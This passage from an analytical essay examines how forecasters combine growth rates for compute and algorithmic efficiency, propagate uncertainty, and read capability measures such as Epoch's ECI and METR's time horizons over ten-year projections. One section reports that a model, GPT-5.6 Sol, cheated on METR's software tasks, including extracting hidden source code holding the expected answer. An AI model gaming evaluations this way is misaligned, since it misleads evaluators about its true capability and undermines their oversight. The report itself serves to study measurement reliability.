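The calculation of AI research effort also counts better hardware twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse support their 10× for running efficiency with a fall in prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and a better model later cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in under three years. Part of that drop came from cheaper chips. But the 2.5× growth in compute for running models already includes better chips, because it measures computing power rather than spending. Dividing out their own estimate of 1.35× a year for chip performance per dollar would lower the product from 25× to about 19×.

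Their second argument for the 10× is that each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of given ability. Since effective training compute grows about 10× a year, running efficiency should too. A footnote gives some support for the halving from a simple board game, in which ten times more training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen.

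For language models, however, the same footnote reaches a different answer. Training compute falls with the square of model size when the data shrink in proportion, so running efficiency grows only with the square root of training efficiency:

√10 × 2.5 = 3.2 × 2.5 ≈ 8

By this rule, AI research effort would grow about 8× a year, a third of the published 25×. Using the 3× a year from the price study by Gundlach and colleagues gives a similar result, 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. These two rough estimates are not conclusive, but both suggest that 25× a year is too high for growth in the number of equally capable copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that developers could instead run smarter models, which could be worth more than extra copies.

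Another problem with the step from 25× to 75× is that many post-training methods rely on longer reasoning, which takes computing power away from running extra copies. The 25× holds only if all the additional computing power goes into copies.

Post-training can also be counted twice through the efficiency estimate. The 3× that MacAskill and Moorhouse use comes from a study of pretraining alone, so a separate factor for post-training is at least consistent with it. Anson Ho's newer estimate of 10× in Epoch AI's newsletter already includes post-training. A forecaster who switched to the 10× but kept the separate 3× for post-training would get 4.5 × 10 × 3 = 135 instead of 45. Benchmark-based estimates, such as 6× from model families, are in between.

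### Factors that move together

A product can describe past growth correctly even if its factors influenced each other. Growth of 5× in compute and 3× in efficiency makes 15×, whatever caused the efficiency gain. But if efficiency gains depend on scale, a fall in compute growth to 2× would also change the efficiency factor, so the product would not be 2 × 3 = 6.

Funding also links the factors. Aschenbrenner expects efficiency gains to become harder to find, but he also expects companies to spend rapidly growing sums looking for them. The same companies pay for the chips, so a fall in investment would probably slow growth in both compute and efficiency, and a boom could speed up both.

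MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn about extending one factor far beyond the others. Compute and better algorithms complement each other, and the published rates describe the benefit of small increases in each. A developer who kept compute constant and improved the algorithms a million-fold might therefore not get the performance that a million-fold increase in effective compute suggests.

### How the errors combine

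The uncertainty in a product is easiest to calculate with logarithms. Because ln g_E = ln g_C + ln g_A, independent errors combine by adding their variances:

σ_E² = σ_C² + σ_A²

Here σ is the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm. If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre and an 80% interval extends 1.282, so a published interval can be converted into a standard deviation.

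Take Epoch AI's growth of 5× a year in training compute, with a 90% interval of 4–6×, and Ho's efficiency estimate of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2–50×. The central estimate for effective compute is 50× a year. The standard deviations are:

- compute: (ln 6 − ln 4) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 0.12
- efficiency: (ln 50 − ln 2) ÷ (2 × 1.282) = 1.26
- product: √(0.12² + 1.26²) = 1.26

An 80% interval for the product extends by a factor of e^(1.282 × 1.26), or about 5, in each direction, so it runs from 10× to 250× growth in effective compute per year.

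Efficiency accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance. If Epoch AI knew the growth of training compute exactly, the interval would still be about 10–250×, whereas exact knowledge of efficiency growth would shrink it to about 43–59×. More precise chip counts would therefore hardly improve this forecast, while even a mediocre new measurement of efficiency could help a lot.

This does not hold for every pair of estimates. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 13.5× has an 80% interval of roughly 5–33× if we combine the 90% interval for compute growth since 2022 (1.5–11.8×) with the original 95% interval for efficiency (1.8–6.3×), and compute contributes about four-fifths of the variance.

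Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives too wide a range, because it assumes that both estimates are wrong in the same direction and by a large amount. In the first example, correcting for this only narrows the range from 8–300× to 10–250×, because one factor accounts for most of the uncertainty. The correction is larger when both factors are uncertain. Aschenbrenner's total of 3–6 OOM for the years after GPT-4 comes from adding the ends of 2–3 and 1–3 OOM. If the two ranges are equally likely to contain the truth and their errors are independent, the combined range is about 3.4–5.6 OOM.

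A factor without an interval causes the opposite problem, because it adds no uncertainty to the product. Multiplying by exactly 3 for post-training, the least well-supported factor, triples both ends of the range but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Genewein and colleagues also give no interval for their product, though they say the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller. Their calculation gives about 7× to 24× if it uses the original efficiency interval of 1.8–6.3× and holds the two hardware factors fixed, so rounding 11.25 down to 10 is only a small precaution.

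The mean of such a distribution is also much higher than its median. In the example with a central estimate (median) of 50×, the mean is about 110× because the few very high values raise it. A forecaster who reports "expected growth" should therefore say whether the figure is the mean or the median.

All these intervals assume that the errors in compute and efficiency are independent, which is only roughly true. Analysts often calculate efficiency from compute estimates, so if they overestimate compute growth, they will underestimate efficiency growth, and the two errors partly cancel in the product. In the method that Whitfill and colleagues applied to time horizons, they cancel completely, because the product restores the compute growth that the method subtracts. In forecasts of future growth, however, compute and efficiency both depend on funding, which widens the range.

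Even perfect correlation between the errors would make little difference to the 80% interval for the 50× estimate, because the compute error is so small. The interval would be about 9–290× if the errors always moved together and 12–210× if they always moved in opposite directions.

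## Translating effective compute into capability

To forecast what AI systems will be able to do, a forecaster needs to know how much capability increases with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Capability has no natural unit, so the answer can't simply be "ten times as much". Researchers have to choose a scale, and the same progress can look slow, steady or explosive depending on their choice.

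### The same progress on four scales

Training loss falls as a power of compute. Under the Transformer curve from the LSTM experiments, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 per cent of the loss above the floor of 1.9. A benchmark's percentage score follows an S-shaped curve, barely moving while the test is too hard, then climbing quickly and flattening near 100 per cent. The ECI has risen roughly linearly over time, and METR's time horizon has grown by roughly the same factor each year.

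The table shows a hypothetical developer whose effective compute grows 10× a year from 10²² FLOP. Each tenfold increase adds 8 ECI points. A model with an ECI of 150 scores 50 per cent on the benchmark. The time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, a rough relation Epoch AI observed when it launched the index.

| Year | Effective compute | Loss | Benchmark score | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
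| 0 | 1 | 2.68 | 0.8% | 134 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 10 | 2.53 | 8% | 142 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | 2.41 | 50% | 150 | 1.5 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.31 | 92% | 158 | 4.6 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.23 | 99% | 166 | 14 hours |

The four measures give different but accurate descriptions of the same progress. Measured by loss, progress is slowing, since the yearly improvement shrinks from 0.15 to 0.08. On the benchmark, progress starts late, rises quickly for two years and stops. The ECI rises steadily. The time horizon appears to accelerate, gaining 20 minutes in the first year and more than 9 hours in the fourth, but its logarithm rises as steadily as the ECI.

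Benchmark percentages are the riskiest of these to extrapolate. After year 1, a straight line through the two available scores would predict 92 per cent in another eleven years, but the developer reaches that score in two. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes the same point about tests of remote work and robotics. Current systems would do very badly on these tests, so a linear extrapolation might put success decades or centuries away, but benchmark scores have repeatedly departed from a linear trend.

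Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between. Growth would be linear if each equal step in capability required multiplying effective compute by the same factor, and exponential if capability rose in proportion to effective compute. They think a definitive answer is impossible, but take accelerating scores on many benchmarks as a sign that capability has recently grown faster than linearly. That evidence is weak, because scores that follow an S-curve accelerate in its lower half even when the underlying progress is steady. The answer also depends on the scale used to measure capability. In the example, the ECI grows linearly, while the time horizon grows exponentially (by 3× a year, not 10×).

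An abrupt change of pace is better evidence of acceleration than a gradual curve, because a change of scale can create or remove a gradual curve, as it does in the table. If the ECI suddenly started rising twice as fast, the rate on any other smooth scale would also double at that moment.

### How Epoch AI builds its capabilities index

The ECI uses the statistical model from the 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues:

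expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the capability of an AI model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and α controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share no benchmark.

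Epoch AI's collection covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary because the data cannot determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every α.

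The ECI calculation uses neither dates nor training compute, so the straight-line rise in scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption. But the rise is straight on a scale where equal steps mean equal changes in the log-odds of a correct answer. A different S-shaped curve would space the same models differently, and the rise might no longer be straight. Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

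A single number also hides differences between skills. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. The problem is worse when the comparison includes people. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, therefore replaces the single scale with four.

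### From 6 points a year to 14

Epoch AI fits separate lines to the scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that set a record for their group when they came out. Scores rose 6 points a year across the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and 14 points a year across the thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

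The first reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. In September 2024, the reasoning models' line was almost 5 points above the other line, equivalent to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A single line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 would combine this jump with both slopes and give 11 points a year, which was not the rate in either period.

At 5 points per doubling, 6 points a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows 2.3× annually, and 14 points to one that grows 7×. The conversion is approximate. Ho and colleagues fitted a similar one to an earlier version of the scale:

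time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Frontier capability rose by an estimated 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This means the horizon grew 7.6× a year, with a range of about 5× to 12×. The conversion turns a modest uncertainty on a linear scale into a large one, and compounding widens it further.

Epoch AI's line, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, predicts an ECI of 170 at the end of the year, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), about 6 points above the line for early November and close to the top of its interval. One high score does not establish a faster trend, and the score may not be strictly comparable with the line because Epoch AI had changed its method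 a week earlier.

### What the Bayesian revision changed

Before the revision, Epoch AI estimated uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. This gave GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a 90% interval of 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. We can't tell from the overlap how likely Fable 5 is to be the better model, because some errors, such as underestimating a benchmark's difficulty, affect both scores and partly cancel in the comparison.

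On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian model for the ECI. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry write that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The earlier method produced one best fit, while the Bayesian calculation produces many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. To compare two AI models, an analyst can calculate the share of sets in which one beats the other.

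No statistical method can recover information that a saturated benchmark does not contain. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, illustrates this with a simplified model of FrontierMath's hardest tier. In the model, a score of 50 per cent implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95 per cent implies 176, give or take 4. The slope of the S-curve is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the score, which is 0.25 at 50 per cent but under 0.05 at 95 per cent. The same error in the score therefore produces an error in the ECI about five times as large.

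Perfect scores are harder still, because the curve never reaches 100 per cent. An analyst can clip them to a slightly lower value, but Tim H (2026) finds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of value affects the revised index. On the invented benchmark in the table, 99 per cent and 99.9 per cent are almost 8 ECI points apart. Other benchmarks would reduce the effect, but the newest models are likely to have the most perfect scores, and those models determine the end of the trend line.

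### METR's time horizons and the choice of window

METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the time people needed for each task. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, regardless of how long the AI takes.

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some of the best-known models:

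| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 2.9 years, or 6× a year. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 it grew fourfold in six months, or 16× a year. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 were exact, annual growth could be about 3× to nearly 500× since GPT-5, and 4× to 11× since GPT-4.

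Fitted trends are less sensitive to a single model, but they still depend on the start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives three doubling times.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth a year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 13× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 48× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | about 290× |

"METR's trend" is ambiguous unless a forecaster states the period it covers. The original study found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, or 3.3× a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a figure from MIT Technology Review of four months for the original plot, or 8× a year, which is closer to the fit since 2023.

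The longest window probably understates the current rate if reasoning models changed the pace. The shortest relies on fewer, more recent models, whose horizons are the hardest to measure. As a partial check, an ECI gain of 14 points a year, at 5 points per doubling of the horizon, implies that the horizon doubles every 130 days. That is much slower than METR's 89 days for roughly the same period. The two measures cover different skills, and METR's tasks are concentrated in software, where developers have made a great effort. Still, given this comparison, 17× a year looks more like the upper end of a range than a central estimate.

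### Why the success rate matters

A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because the model succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks. As long as the S-curve keeps its shape, both horizons grow by the same factor, and the 80% horizon reaches each task length later.

Suppose the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon. It must double 2.3 times to reach the current 50% horizon, which takes about 15 months if horizons double every 196 days and 7 months if they double every 89. The choice of success rate then changes the date in a forecast but not the growth factor. If models become more reliable on tasks they can already sometimes do, the curve of success rate against task length will steepen and the gap between the two horizons will narrow.

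In the same example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours. Many employers would want more than 80% reliability, and if the curve held as far as 99%, the model's horizon at that level would be only three and a half minutes. Measuring a 99% horizon would require a very large number of short tasks scored with almost no errors, so the figure is better read as a caution about the phrase "can do 12-hour tasks" than as an estimate.

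### Measurements above 16 hours

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. METR therefore gave Claude Mythos Preview's result as "at least 16 hours" and treats estimates beyond that length as unreliable. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is so high because that model had already solved some of the hardest tasks.

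Cheating made the next measurement worse. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Three ways of treating such attempts give very different horizons, which Buntz (2026) sets out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*:

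- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, METR's standard rule
- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR considers none of these numbers robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Where GPT-5.6 Sol falls on a trend line would therefore depend mostly on which scoring rule the analyst chose.

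METR updated the series on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, some capabilities kept improving exponentially on tasks with automatically checkable answers, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

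Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A growth factor measured on those tasks may not apply to others, such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear.

### Capability gained per order of magnitude

The elasticity γ that Whitfill and colleagues used to infer algorithmic efficiency also serves as an exchange rate between effective compute and the time horizon. In their model the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ, so their estimate of 0.454 has these consequences:

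- Ten times the effective compute gives a horizon 10^0.454 = 2.8 times as long.
- Doubling the horizon takes 2^(1/0.454) = 4.6 times the effective compute.
- A tenfold longer horizon takes about 160 times the effective compute.

The estimate comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than usual, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. γ is the slope of the horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes. A common slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

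The curve levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised the explained share to 95 per cent. A curve whose elasticity falls as compute grows fitted better still, at 97 per cent. They treat this as weak evidence of diminishing returns, but if returns do diminish, a constant γ will overestimate the gains from much larger runs.

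An elasticity of 0.454 fits the long-run trend well. If effective compute grows 15× a year, the horizon should grow by 15^0.454, or 3.4× a year, and METR's series has grown 3.6× a year since 2019. The shorter windows fit much less well. With the same elasticity, horizon growth of 6.9× a year would require effective compute to grow about 70× a year, and 17× a year, which corresponds to the 89-day doubling time, would require more than 500×. Effective compute has almost certainly not grown that fast. Either the 89-day doubling time is partly noise, or a given increase in effective compute now lengthens the horizon more than it did in 2024. The second explanation is plausible because both model families in the estimate predate widespread reasoning training.

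Comparing models within a family is another way to estimate how many ECI points a given increase in effective compute adds. Llama 3.1 has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, so compute rises in proportion to size. Epoch AI scores them at 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. The largest scores 13.6 points above the smallest with 1.7 orders of magnitude more compute, or 8 points per order of magnitude. The first step gives 11 points per order of magnitude and the second fewer than 5, so returns diminish here too. In the Llama 2 family, the 70-billion version scores 15 points higher than the 7-billion version.

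For the ECI to rise 14 points a year, effective compute would have to grow about 9× a year at 15 points per order of magnitude, or about 56× at 8 points. The published products of 10–15× a year fit only the first rate. The intervals on older models' scores are wide (Llama 3.1's smallest version could be anywhere from 104 to 121), so converting effective compute into ECI points adds considerable uncertainty even for a forecaster who knows effective compute exactly.

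The elasticity of 0.454 applies to effective compute, or to training compute when algorithms stay fixed. Whitfill and colleagues found that the horizon of OpenAI's models and the company's total research compute, which includes experiments, grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. This puts the apparent elasticity close to 1, which is higher than 0.454 because the growing research compute also helped produce better algorithms. Applying the higher value to effective compute would count algorithmic progress twice.

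### Index scores and real work

The Epoch Automation Reports test models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grade them by the standard expected of employees. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent of the marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores.

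Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems can do better on benchmarks than in practical work. Benchmarks often compare new AI systems with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. The employee standard is also a threshold. Work that earns two-thirds of the marks may still need so much correction that an employer saves little. Years of steady gains on the ECI could therefore have a small effect on a job before a further gain of the same size has a large effect.

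AI agents have improved faster at freelance work, though from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures the share of paid projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3. The newer models also had better supporting software, which may account for some of the gain.

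The ranking differs slightly from the ECI's, where GPT-5.5 is one point ahead of Opus 4.8, a gap well within the margin of error. The sixfold rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent also can't be used to estimate a growth factor, because a second rise by the same factor would bring the share to almost 100 per cent and a third would be impossible.

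## How a ten-year projection responds to the assumed factor

A quantity that grows by a constant factor g each year grows by a factor of g¹⁰ over ten years. The table shows this ten-year growth for six published factors, and how long each would take to produce a million-fold gain.

| Growth a year | Where the factor comes from | Total after ten years | Years to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
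| 3× | Pretraining efficiency, 2012–2023 | 59,000× | 12.6 |
| 4× | Compute of the largest training runs | 1 million× | 10.0 |
| 6× | Training efficiency, from model families | 60 million× | 7.7 |
| 10× | Effective compute of all AI hardware | 10¹⁰× | 6.0 |
| 25× | Equally capable AI systems that could run at once | about 10¹⁴× | 4.3 |
| 60× | Catch-up efficiency, weighted mean | 6 × 10¹⁷× | 3.4 |

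Most of these factors describe different quantities, so the rows are not forecasts of the same thing. But the estimates for efficiency alone include 3×, 6× and 60× a year, and after ten years the total at 60× is ten trillion times the total at 3×.

### Small errors in the yearly factor

If a forecaster sets g 10 per cent too high, the ten-year total is 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times what it should be, whether g is 3 or 60. After two years, the same error makes the total only 21 per cent too high. Doubling g multiplies the ten-year total by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

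Rounding the annual factor can therefore change a ten-year projection substantially. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind round 11.25× a year down to 10×, which lowers their ten-year total by a factor of 3.2. MacAskill and Moorhouse report 13.5× as "over 10×", and compounding 10× instead of 13.5× understates the ten-year total by a factor of 20. Rounding the total after compounding introduces much less error. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that algorithmic efficiency could improve 835-fold over a decade and round this up to 1,000-fold, a change of only 20 per cent.

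Published intervals also widen quickly over ten years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in the compute of the largest language models is 4–6× a year, which compounds to between 1 million× and 60 million×. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online forecasting tool, starts from efficiency in computer vision growing by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. After ten years, the central rate gives a gain of 10,000×, while the ends of the interval give about 280× and 56 million×.

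Even these ranges can leave out the effect of choosing which models to include. Including the two AlphaGo systems lowers Epoch AI's estimate of annual growth in compute after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3×. The 90% interval for the lower estimate is 2.8–4.1×, which does not contain 4.2×. Over ten years, the difference between the two estimates changes the projected compute by a factor of 11.

### The DeepMind report's ten-year figures

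At 10× a year, effective compute would grow 10 billion-fold in a decade. As a hypothetical illustration, Genewein and colleagues write that for each AI system that can run today, more systems could run in ten years than there are people on Earth.

Growth in investment, at 2.5× a year, supplies about 9,500-fold of that increase. Even without it, better chips and more efficient methods of running models would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of 4 a year, or a million-fold over ten years. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost:

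- about $250,000 after six years
- about $15,000 after eight years
- just under $1,000 after ten years

At the unrounded 4.5×, the last figure would be about $290.

Market prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster than 4× a year. The report cites estimates of 5–10× from Gundlach and colleagues and an average of 13× from another analysis. At 5× a year, the $1 billion workload would cost about $100 after a decade, and at 13× it would cost less than one cent. But competition explains part of the fall, and there is little reason to expect a price war to last ten years. The 4× rate is better for a long projection, although it still assumes two trends will continue unchanged.

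Genewein and colleagues warn that uncertainty margins "rapidly explode" under exponential growth, so decision-makers may not learn much from a mean or median prediction. They also point out that more advanced systems may need far more compute, and that companies may use much of the additional supply for research or simulations. The cost of useful AI work could therefore fall more slowly than the example suggests.

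They still expect much of the work that today's AI can do to become cheap, even if their estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude or the trends last only five more years. After five years at 4× a year, the cost of the $1 billion workload would fall to about $1 million. The prediction that costs will fall is fairly robust, but the dollar amounts are not.

The report also gives a three-year projection, in which effective compute grows 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. A 10 per cent error in g changes that figure by a factor of 1.3 and the ten-year figure by a factor of 2.6.

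MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort currently grows 25× a year, but they use different average rates for the ten-year scenarios in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In the moderate scenario, the average is at least 12× a year, because they expect power and other limits to slow the growth of training runs. In the rapid scenario, AI speeds up its own development and the average is at least 50×. Compounded over ten years, these rates give total growth of about 10¹¹ and 10¹⁷. A constant 25× gives about 10¹⁴, which is a thousand times the moderate total and a thousandth of the rapid one.

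### Why dates move less than levels

The time T needed to reach a gain of R is:

T = log R ÷ log g

The date when a projection reaches a given level depends on g only through its logarithm, so a large change in g moves that date much less than it moves the level in a fixed year. Raising g from 3× to 25× a year increases the ten-year total 1.6 billion-fold, but shortens the time to a million-fold gain only from 12.6 years to 4.3. Dates are more sensitive to errors in g when growth is slow. Setting g 10 per cent too high brings the projected million-fold gain forward by three months at 10× a year and by a year at 3×.

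In METR's original study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Over ten years, doubling every 166 days would produce a horizon 110 times as long as doubling every 240 days would.

METR wanted to know when AI would complete software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, which would have to double another 6.5 times to reach that length. Those doublings take 3.7 years at the central rate, 3.0 at the fast end and 4.3 at the slow end. METR's own calculation, which starts from the fitted trend instead of o3, gives a date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

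METR says this two-year range leaves out the two main sources of uncertainty, which are future changes in the trend and doubts about whether METR's tasks represent real work. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moves the date to as early as 2027, a shift as large as the range itself.

### When the required level is unknown

METR could choose a target of 167 hours because it measures the horizon directly. Forecasts based on effective compute usually need to estimate how much compute a given capability requires, and that estimate can be much less certain than the growth rate. If the requirement turns out to be ten times higher, the forecast date moves later by 1 ÷ log₁₀ g years. The delay is 2.1 years at 3× a year, one year at 10× and about eight and a half months at 25×.

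A report by Tom Davidson on the website of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimates the gap between AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. His best guess is that closing the gap would take 10,000 times more effective compute, which would take four years at a constant 10× a year. The median in his simulation is three years, equivalent to average growth of about 22× a year, partly because AI speeds up research in his model. If the gap were 1,000,000 times instead, closing it at 10× a year would take six years.

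Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative AI model span a much wider range, about 22 orders of magnitude, as she said in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 episode of the AXRP podcast. Compute would take 22 years to cross that range if it grew 10× a year, and 46 years at 3×. She thought the uncertainty within her model was probably larger than the uncertainty about what the model left out.

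Cotra's method estimates how much compute AI might need, partly from estimates of the brain's computing capacity. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, modest changes to these biological estimates can move the predicted date by decades. The review also criticizes the method for assuming that matching the brain's compute would lead to general intelligence. If that assumption is wrong, a more precise growth factor would not fix the forecast, because the compute threshold itself would be wrong.

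### Errors in the rate and yearly shocks

Even with a known target, a forecast can miss because the forecaster misjudged the average growth rate or because growth varied from year to year. An error in the average rate grows in proportion to time. If the estimated rate is 0.1 OOM a year too high, the forecast is 0.2 OOM too high after two years and 1 OOM, or tenfold, too high after ten. Independent yearly shocks partly cancel, so their combined effect grows more slowly, with the square root of time. Shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM a year produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 OOM after ten years.

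Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, combine both errors in a model called a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so an unusually large drop in cost one year lowers the starting point for all later years. In a conventional trend-line model, the next observation instead falls around the original line again. They found that the random walk model gave more accurate forecasts on average than the trend line, especially over short periods.

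If the forecaster estimates the rate from the last m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error after T years is:

variance = s² × (T + T²/m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, measured on the same logarithmic scale as the forecast. The first part, s²T, comes from the T future shocks. The second part, s²T²/m, comes from error in the estimated rate. The rate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is s²/m, and projecting it over T years multiplies that variance by T². The two parts are equal when T = m. When the forecast covers more years than the data, error in the rate adds more variance than the future shocks do.

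Suppose s = 0.2 OOM, so that growth in a typical year differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6, and m = 6. The standard deviations and 80% ranges are then:

| Years ahead | From shocks (OOM) | From the rate (OOM) | Combined (OOM) | 80% range, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 1.9× |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 2.6× |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 6× |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 21× |

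With median growth of 10× a year, the two-year forecast is 100×, with a range of about 38× to 260×. The ten-year forecast is 10 billion×, with a range of about 500 million× to 210 billion×. The ends of the ten-year range correspond to average growth of 7.4× and 13.6× a year, which many forecasters would consider a precise estimate, even though the ten-year forecast looks very vague.

The example also assumes that the forecaster knows s. A forecaster with only six yearly changes would have to estimate s too, and the errors would then follow Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. This widens the ten-year range from 21× to about 33× in either direction.

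The formula also assumes that the quantity is measured accurately each year, which is not true of effective compute. The 80% interval calculated earlier from Anson Ho's efficiency estimate is 10–250× a year. If the true rate stayed constant for a decade, the interval for total growth would be 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁴. Random yearly variation adds little to this 14-order-of-magnitude range.

### How the formula performed on past technologies

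Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each possible past date, they estimated the rate from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

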